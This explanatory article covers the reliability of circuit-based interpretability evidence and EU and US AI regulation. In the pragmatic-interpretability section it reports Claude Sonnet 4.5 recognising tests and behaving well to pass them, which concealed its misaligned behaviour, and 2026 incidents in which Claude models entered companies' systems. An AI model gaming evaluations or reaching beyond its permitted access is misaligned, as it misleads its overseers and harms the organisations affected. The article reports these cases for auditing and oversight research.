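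An analyst has to make a choice at every step. Mahale varied seven of these choices: the edge-scoring method, the values that replace the removed ones, the method of corrupting prompts, the measure of success, the threshold for success, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Together they made 15,840 combinations, after Mahale excluded one scoring method that crashed because of a library error. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the other 8,279 produced none.

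A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. The statement recorded whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. Mahale published the program and fixed its rules before the main run. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in the model's output would have mixed with variation in the circuits.

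The *flip rate* is the probability that two different combinations of settings give different statements. If n is the number of combinations that gave a particular statement and N is the total, then

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts produce three statements, and four of them agree on the first, three on the second and three on the third. Counting each pair in both orders, there are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, of which 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 agree. The flip rate is 1 − 24/90, or 73%.

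Under Mahale's filing criterion, evidence is fit to file at a tolerance α if the share of the most common statement is at least 1 − α. In the example, the share is 40%, which fails even at a generous tolerance of 20%. If nine of the ten analysts agreed, the share would be 90% and the flip rate 20%, and the statement would pass at tolerances of 10% and 20% but not at 5%.

The real results were close to those of the first example. Statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it came from a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. These cannot both be correct descriptions of where the model does this task. Mahale also wrote a version in simpler language for people affected by an AI system's decision. Its simplest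 form allowed only two possible statements, and the results still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

### What the disagreement depends on

A regulator could try to reduce the disagreement by prescribing some of the settings. Mahale calculated how often statements would still differ if all analysts made the same choice for one setting.

| What all analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
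|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Way of corrupting prompts | 70.9% |
| Threshold for success | 70.7% |
| Way of scoring edges | 70.2% |
| Replacement values | 70.1% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Prescribing the measure of success helps most, but a majority of pairs still disagree. A regulator looking only at the circuits would not choose to prescribe it, because it explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, while the combination of replacement values and corrupted prompts explained 78.8%.

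The last row of the table is the most favourable comparison. It covers pairs of circuits with the same number of edges and compares only which layers matter most. The two analysts still disagree more than a quarter of the time.

To test whether the circuits contained any information, Mahale compared them with random circuits of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27.5% of pairs for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. The search therefore finds some real information, but not reliably enough for filing. When circuits of all sizes were pooled, the random ones produced different statements in 67.7% of pairs, a lower rate than the discovered ones, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component of the model and so always leads to the same statement.

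The same effect makes the 41.1% figure look better than it should. Most of the combinations that led to the most common statement produced circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, and all circuits of those sizes gave the same statement. Random circuits of these sizes also always give matching statements, so this agreement is weak evidence about the model.

A natural objection is that the circuits might differ only on the surface. Mahale cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. If this were the case here, two circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. They gave matching results on 60% of prompts, but that is about what chance would produce. For example, two unrelated circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts would match on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement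 that corrects for this, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The value for these circuits was 0.015.

This answers the objection better for some circuits than for others. The largest circuits were right on up to 95% of prompts and matched each other on up to 92%, so they mostly differed in which few prompts they got wrong. At the other extreme, accuracy was only 51%, and a third of the combinations produced circuits with just 10 edges. A careful analyst might not submit a circuit that hardly performs the task, so disagreement among the circuits analysts would submit may be lower than 73.2%.

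The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale states that nobody knows whether the result holds at larger scale. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a small model with a different design, and registered in advance what would count as a failure to replicate. The study's options all came from one software library, so a wider set might produce more disagreement. The 73.2% figure does not apply to attribution graphs, which involve different choices, including which transcoder to use, how much to prune and how to group the features.

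Mahale proposes that anyone who files a circuit should also file its share of agreement, meaning the share of defensible settings that support the filed statement. The company would list those settings with a citation for each and publish the code that turns circuits into statements. The regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct. However, the company would have to repeat the search under every combination of settings, which is feasible for GPT-2 small but could take a great deal of computation for a commercial model.

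### Why one behaviour can have several circuits

Mahale's starting point was a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, which concluded that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation by the field's own criteria. An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan's *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six nodes. Its output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1, an operation written as ⊕. The nodes compute

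- node 1: x₂
- nodes 2 and 3: x₁
- nodes 4 and 5: x₁ ⊕ x₂
- node 6: always 0

Nodes 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the output is always x₂. Node 1 alone is a circuit that reproduces this output, but so is the pair of nodes 2 and 4, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The two circuits share no nodes, and each needs all of its nodes. According to the first, the network copies x₂, while according to the second, it mixes the two inputs and then undoes the mixing. Both circuits are right on all four possible inputs, so further testing cannot decide between them. Removing nodes from the full network cannot decide either, because removing node 1 or node 2 changes the output.

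*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict between two peer-reviewed studies, which reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct, and that their results were not comparable because their methods differed.

Faithfulness scores are another source of disagreement. According to Mahale, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers remove parts of a model, so a score partly reflects the researcher's method. Lan and colleagues point out that using logits (the raw scores a model gives each word) instead of probabilities can also change which components seem most important.

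Two reasonable measures of a component's importance can lead to different circuits. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that component A matters on one prompt and component B on another, and that each prompt has only two possible answers. Removing A cuts the right answer's lead in logits from 6 to 3, which lowers its probability from 99.8% to 95.3%. Removing B turns a lead of 1 into a deficit of 1, which lowers the probability from 73% to 27%. A has the larger effect in logits, 3 compared with 2, but B's effect on probability is about ten times A's. An analyst who keeps only the top component would therefore keep A when measuring in logits and B when measuring in probability.

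Some measures also test different properties of a circuit. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves on its own, and *comprehensiveness* measures how much the model loses without the circuit. In Mahale's study, 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency produced no acceptable circuit, compared with 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness. Earlier work that Mahale cites found that researchers can inflate both scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanation.

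### Circuits with guarantees

Several groups have responded by trying to prove that a circuit has certain properties. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a circuit's dependence on the examples used to find it. The researchers delete a random part of the examples, search for the circuit, and repeat this many times with different deletions. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is missing from more than that share. They make no decision about the remaining components and leave them out.

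With high confidence, these decisions stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is about 5.7, so the guarantee covers any five changes.

Leaving out the unstable components also improved the circuits. In an image model, the certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept a neuron for teeth but left out one for birds, which had apparently been included because of the particular photographs used. On unfamiliar kinds of images, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones. On language tasks with GPT-2 small, they had up to 80% fewer edges with the same or better accuracy.

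But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. An analyst who uses different replacement values or another measure of success could get a different certified circuit. In Mahale's study, the wording and sampling of the prompts had almost no effect on the final statement, but Anani and colleagues cite evidence that paraphrasing prompts can markedly change the circuit itself. Certification may therefore matter more for claims about particular components than for broad statements about layers.

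Hadad and colleagues deal with a circuit's faithfulness more directly. Researchers usually compare a circuit with its model on a sample of inputs, and the two may disagree on an input just outside the sample. Hadad and colleagues require them to agree on every input in a continuous region:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

where f_C(z) is the circuit's output, f_G(z) the full network's, and δ the largest difference allowed. To check this, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves facts about neural networks, then determines whether any input in the region could push the outputs further apart than δ. They use a similar construction to prove that the circuit stays faithful when the values outside it vary over a continuous range, which removes some of the arbitrariness in choosing replacement values.

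The experiments used standard image models from research on verification. For circuits that researchers had found by sampling, even infinitesimal changes broke the agreement. The guarantee is therefore valuable, but proving it takes a lot of computation. To find a circuit from which no single part can be removed, the algorithm may need a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of parts. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, that could require on the order of a billion separate proofs.

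Even that circuit might not be the smallest. In the six-node network, nodes 1, 2 and 3 together compute the right output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But removing both 2 and 3 leaves node 1, which computes the right output on its own.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gets closer to language models, but it does so by changing the model. The work began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters that had to close a quotation or bracket with the matching mark. Each task had 128 possible inputs. A solver, a program that proves a logical statement or finds a counterexample, confirmed that the circuit for each task gave the right answer on every input, was unaffected by irrelevant changes, needed every one of its edges and tolerated small disturbances in the final residual stream.

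For the last of these, Somani derived an exact condition for models without a final normalisation step. If the right answer leads a competitor by m, and the output vectors of the two answers are u and u′, then no disturbance of up to ε in each number can change the decision as long as

m > ε · Σ |uᵢ − u′ᵢ|

With a lead of 2 and vectors whose entries differ by 100 in total, the answer is safe from any disturbance smaller than 0.02.

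Somani scaled the method to the size of GPT-2 by replacing several of the model's mathematical operations with ones that are easier to verify, removing normalisation, and swapping attention heads for short programs. A circuit of three edges then passed all four tests on 1,280 prompts about quotation marks, and the check took 67 seconds. Somani states that the proof applies to a modified model on a fixed list of prompts, and reports a counterexample outside the list. For the bracket task, the circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads.

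Somani's results also suggest that if a model is trained further after part of it has been verified, that part may stop affecting the model's behavior. When Somani installed a program in the small model and retrained the model to recover its performance, it learned to do the task correctly by another route, and the program no longer mattered. Somani fixed this in the small model by suppressing the programs during retraining, one at a time and together, and by replacing another attention head to which the mechanism had moved. In the GPT-2-sized model, Somani froze everything outside the programs during the final adjustments so that they could not create a new route.

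Such proofs are currently available for small image models, models of a few thousand parameters, and specially prepared versions of larger models. They also don't show that a circuit is the only correct one. In the six-node example, both circuits would pass verification because each is exactly right.

### Shared rules for analysts

Lan and colleagues think the field needs common rules for checking its own claims. They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that do not fit into papers. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and auditors would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Early examples of guidelines include testing a method on a random model to confirm that it fails, reporting cases where the method didn't work, and following up a probe with an intervention. Other fields already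 have similar rules, such as biology's minimum reporting standards for gene-expression experiments.

The paper calls for such a system but warns against relying on one until researchers have tested and refined it. It also warns that a study can pass a checklist without being sound. Common settings have the same weakness. If a standard prescribed all seven of the choices that Mahale varied, two analysts would get the same circuit almost every time, but only because they had made the same choices, and both could be consistently wrong. A standard would still prevent a company from trying thousands of settings and filing the statement it liked best.

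### Complete understanding or useful tools?

Much of the case for circuits has rested on the hope that researchers would eventually understand models completely. According to Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of safety research, people who knew a model's internal algorithm could predict how it would act in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the aim to an MRI "that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

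Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had turned away from this aim. The team said it would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on concrete tasks (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

Their best example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, so 8% does not precisely measure how the model would behave in real use, but the rise showed that the original result was misleading. The researchers did not need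 to know the circuit behind the behaviour. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) added that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team spent much of 2024 improving them, mostly by reducing the reconstruction error. Nobody knew how low the error had to be for any practical purpose, so the benefit of reducing it was unclear. The team learned more from concrete tests. It had expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

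Nanda's view of complete understanding had changed too. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarised it as a warning that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" because the technical and practical barriers are too great. The team is more cautious in its post, describing near-complete reverse engineering as far out of reach without ruling it out or asking others to stop.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, in particular detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It changed because models' written reasoning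 is becoming less informative, and because Anthropic has had real incidents to investigate, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

The strongest argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on a complete explanation. An auditor can learn from a steering experiment that a test result is unreliable, even if several circuits would explain the model's behaviour equally well. The developer also finds out quickly whether a method works, which matters if models are improving faster than the science.

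Critics object that concrete tasks reward the wrong kind of research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability methods must compete with black-box methods, which avoid the extra work of examining a model's internals. It predicts that the highest-scoring methods will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The post also faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. This is a fair criticism of any single description, but descriptions can still be useful leads. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, one led researchers to faulty training examples that they could then check for themselves.

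A commenter on the DeepMind post argued for research driven by curiosity, because important discoveries often come from people who want to understand something deeply, and the uses of those discoveries are almost impossible to foresee. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its practical effects, least of all over ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true of science in general, but which approach suits interpretability depends largely on how much time is left before models become dangerous.

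Someone who understood every mechanism in a model could in principle rule out a hidden goal. A partial method cannot rule one out just by finding no sign of it, and small improvements may never make that possible.

### Are networks already readable?

In October 2026, Cammarata defended this ambition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers gave up on reading networks directly because they had misinterpreted the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common.

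The argument goes well beyond one neuron. *Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which the researchers took as a sign of superposition. Cammarata reports that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so it was not a hidden way of storing the car. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that later became common, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. This was broadly true across a 300-fold range of network sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

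Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of these activation types had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to gradual growth. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think they were unrelated. If this account is right, researchers could study the network itself instead of an approximation such as a transcoder, and would no longer have to wonder whether a graph shows the model or the approximation.

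The figures are preliminary. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as a single role. Other researchers were divided. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's research during talks about buying Goodfire or working with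 it. Goodfire therefore has a commercial stake in how people receive the claim.

The neuron studies published in November 2026 support part of Cammarata's case, as they also found that most neurons in newer language models have a recognisable role. But these individual roles don't show how neurons work together, and Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

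Clearer neurons would make each circuit easier to understand and test, but an auditor would still have to justify choosing one circuit over another. Every node in the six-node network has an exact and simple meaning, yet two circuits explain the network's output equally well. Mahale's analysts worked with the model's own attention heads and MLPs, without any trained substitute, and still disagreed about which ones mattered.

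## What do regulations ask for, and what happens when they change?

Mahale tested whether circuits are consistent enough to file as evidence under the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Act requires documentation, explanations and monitoring. Evidence from inside a model could support some of these, but the Act doesn't require a circuit or any other particular kind of internal evidence.

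### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is high-risk because of its use, for example in credit scoring or as a safety component in certain regulated products. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind Claude and Gemini, can do many tasks. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on such a model, the bank is the provider of a high-risk system, and the model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models.

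*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes the explanations required for high-risk systems. The provider must write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must then give an explanation to people affected by certain decisions.

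### Documentation and human oversight

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(b) covers how the system and its algorithms work in general, the main design decisions and the reasons for them, what the system is optimised for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A circuit could illustrate a system's logic, but so could an account of its design and training. The annex doesn't define "parameters", which in machine learning usually means a model's weights. Nobody could describe the relevance of billions of weights one by one, so a broader description is probably enough.

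Point 2(e) requires the provider to assess which technical measures would help deployers interpret the system's outputs. Interpreting outputs is different from interpreting the model. A bank employee who sees a credit score of 0.7 needs to know what the number measures, how reliable it is and which facts about the applicant affected it. An attribution graph would give the employee little of this information.

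Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, with instructions that explain the system's capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who understand the system's limits and can step in or override it. Article 14 comes closest to naming interpretability, because it mentions the available interpretation tools as a factor to consider, but it does not specify any tools or require them to read a model's activations.

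*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to turn these articles into practical checks, and it makes little use of model internals. It lists seven checks for human oversight, such as confirming that a person can take manual control and that tamper-evident logs record what the system does. All seven concern the organisation's processes or the finished product. It lists another seven for robustness, and only one of those examines the model itself, by testing whether its stated confidence matches its performance. The list is one group's reading of the law, and Buscemi and colleagues do not present it as exhaustive. The official European standards were still in development when they wrote it, so a future standard could give internals a larger role.

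### Monitoring and the right to an explanation

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and use it to check that the system still complies. This data could include alarms from an activation probe, along with error rates and complaints. The technical documentation must include the monitoring plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

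Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, people can ask for an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. This applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

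For that purpose, the inputs that affected a decision may be more useful than the steps inside the model. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure but can do nothing about a feature in layer 12. Several established methods estimate the effect of each input without access to weights or activations. One of them, SHAP, divides the output among the inputs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a credit system gives these scores:

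| Information available to the system | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor debts | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.70 |
| Debts only | 0.40 |
| Income and debts | 0.55 |

Adding income raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.15 if the debts are already known. SHAP averages the two, so income contributes 0.175. The debts contribute −0.125 by the same calculation, and the two contributions add up to 0.05, the difference between 0.50 and 0.55.

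Sovrano and colleagues rated ten such methods on properties that the Act's explanation duties seem to require. On a scale of 1 to 5, exact SHAP values scored 5 both for including only inputs that influenced the output and for including all of them. LIME, another common method, scored 2 on both and only 1 for stability, because similar cases can produce quite different explanations. The researchers based the scores on their own judgement of the literature, and they warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. They did not rate any method that reads a model's internals, so we can't tell from the study whether circuits would do worse. The methods they rated still give deployers other options, which matters because many deployers have no access to the model's weights.

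### Duties for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a source of systemic risk, must also evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. These additional duties are closer to what developers already use interpretability for, such as audits before release and investigations of incidents. The Act leaves the choice of method largely open.

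The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out more detailed ways to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show that they comply by other means. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Code can therefore encourage a particular kind of testing, but it cannot make it compulsory for every developer.

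### Access to weights and activations

None of the Act's provisions described above names mechanistic interpretability or requires a provider to examine a model's weights or activations. The Act's articles mention weights mainly to exempt developers who publish them from some duties. The 2026 amendment mentions neither weights nor activations.

Regulators could still use some of the Act's powers to examine a model's internals. The amendment allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces many of these rules, to order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This power mostly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so the company usually has the weights. The Office can also appoint outside experts and order a company to keep relevant data. The amendment does not specify whether "access" includes activations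 or only the ability to send prompts, and that may depend on what investigators need.

A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model has to obtain access by contract. Article 25 requires the company and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. The amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the agreement only has to cover what is necessary for compliance, and the supplier of a closed model can argue that documentation and testing through an API, where customers send prompts and receive outputs, are enough.

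Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that concern about powerful frontier models motivates much interpretability research, but these models are often closed to outside analysis.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The EU postponed those rules because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. The amendment also added two bans and changed some definitions.

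| Date | Rules that apply from this date |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on certain sexual material; deadline for systems released before August 2026 to mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, previously due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems connected with regulated products, previously due in August 2027 |
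| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement covers only part of the Act. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the duties for general-purpose models and the earlier bans still apply. The EU also did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, but that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right may therefore have little practical effect before then.

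A high-risk system that is already on the market when the new rules begin to apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, including copies sold later. For example, a company that released a recruitment tool in March 2027 could sell new copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stayed the same. If it changed the design significantly in 2028, the tool would have to meet all of them. The Act's bans apply to older systems too.

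This approach gives companies legal certainty but also a reason to leave old designs unchanged. The amendment does not define a significant change or specify whether fine-tuning counts as one. Comparing a model's features or neurons before and after an update could help show how much it had changed internally, though the size of that change would not necessarily determine whether it was legally significant.

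### The United States

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (NDTV, *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*). In August, the administration reviewed a framework for evaluating models with several companies but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it involves examining a model's internals.

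The government has also used compulsory powers. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Fortune, the controls effectively took both models off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president presented it as an example of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord originally had no dates, but in December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire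 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The companies have agreed when to hire the auditors but not when the auditors must finish their work. The deadlines also don't cover what access the auditors will get. This gap is serious because Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors rarely if ever had access to model internals. An auditor limited to prompts and written policies could not check whether a company's probes work as described.

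The planned controls would at least give interpretability a clear purpose. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and ensure that models don't access digital systems in unexpected ways. Such controls would have to prevent incidents like those in 2026, when Claude models entered real companies' systems. Probes could help detect this behaviour, but so could network restrictions and monitors that read the model's commands.

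Some states have passed binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as such an incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Investigators would have to distinguish deception from a mistake, and evidence from activations could help. But the law does not prescribe a method, and in Anthropic's investigations the written records and behavioural experiments were more informative than the activations.

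New York enacted its own frontier-model law in December 2025. The same month, the White House issued an order to assess state AI laws and potentially limit their effect, according to *White House Executive Order Signals an Effort to Advance a National AI* (2025) by the governance company Credo AI. A developer therefore has to track changes in both state rules and federal policy on those rules.

### Four kinds of rule change

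The checks a provider has to make after a rule change depend mostly on whether the law bans something new, tightens a threshold, adds a duty to document or explain, or changes a date or the range of systems covered. The 2026 amendment makes most of these types of change.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider cannot sell a system intended for this purpose. For any other system, the provider has to check whether users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes. If they could, the system needs reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this, and the provider has to correct any misuse that people observe or report.

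The EU's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A probe could serve as one of these filters, but so could a classifier that reads only the prompt or the finished image. The amendment states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate such material, so finding features in a model that represent nudity would not show a violation. The most direct evidence would come from trying to make the system produce the banned material with its safeguards on. Outputs are less informative when the law bans an inference, as the Act does for employees' emotions at work, because a system may make the inference without displaying it.

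**A stricter threshold.** A provider whose system passed under the old limit has to measure it again under the new one, often with a larger test. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rule allowed a filter to miss 5% of banned requests and now allows only 1%. If a test contains n independent requests and the filter misses none of them, the provider can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below p when

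n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 59 requests if the limit is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. The provider may also have to lower a probe's alarm threshold and accept more false alarms.

A threshold can become stricter without a new law. For the new bans, the EU considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or make it sufficiently unlikely. As filters improve, a safeguard that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028. If accurate probes that need little compute became standard practice, a provider without them might have to justify using something else, even though no rule mentions probes.

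If a new rule requires a provider to document or explain its model, the provider has to check whether its records contain the required information and describe the version now in use, even if the model's behaviour is acceptable. Annex IV requires the documentation to cover relevant changes during a system's life, so an analysis of an earlier version may not be enough. If the law required an explanation of past decisions, the provider would also need to have kept the inputs, and possibly the old weights.

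A company using another developer's model also has to check what access its contract allows. If the contract covers only documentation and API access, the company can test inputs and outputs but cannot produce evidence about the model's internals. Even a provider with full access would have to consider whether a circuit is stable enough to include in a regulatory filing.

When a rule's date or scope changes, the provider has to check whether the system is covered, when the first unit went on the market and whether the design has changed since. The amendment, for example, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features used only for convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. It also moved machinery largely out of the Act's direct requirements and into separate rules for that sector. A manufacturer's model might therefore be subject to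 different requirements even though its weights are the same. Most of the evidence for this check comes from sales records, product descriptions and version histories. Examining the model's internals could help show whether an update changed the design, but it cannot establish a product's intended purpose or release date.

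## Why is circuit tracing not used to check deployed models when the rules change?

No developer appears to have published an account of tracing circuits on live traffic, for legal checks or any other purpose. The nearest examples are research projects that draw graphs to judge individual outputs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and uses it to judge whether the step is correct. This is CRV, the detector that Shen and colleagues compared with their own. *CodeCircuit* (2026) applies a similar idea to computer programs, using a small Gemma model, and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters. Neuronpedia lets anyone draw graphs on its website and has reported almost 5,000 by users, but these are one-off experiments.

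The difficulties are easiest to see by following one rule from its legal text to a working check. Suppose the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, which has applied since February 2025, were new, and a company had to check a model already in use for compliance.

### A rule about emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a way of typing. The ban therefore doesn't cover systems that classify the mood of a written text, and it also doesn't cover those that detect pain or fatigue. A system may also detect a smile or a raised voice, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from it.

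A call centre might use a tool built on a general-purpose speech model to transcribe each call and rate the employee from 1 to 10. The tool's output never mentions emotions, but the rating might depend on how angry the employee sounds. Each recording also contains the voice of a customer, whom the ban does not protect. The Commission's examples show that whether the ban applies depends heavily on the circumstances.

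| Use of the system | Position under the guidelines |
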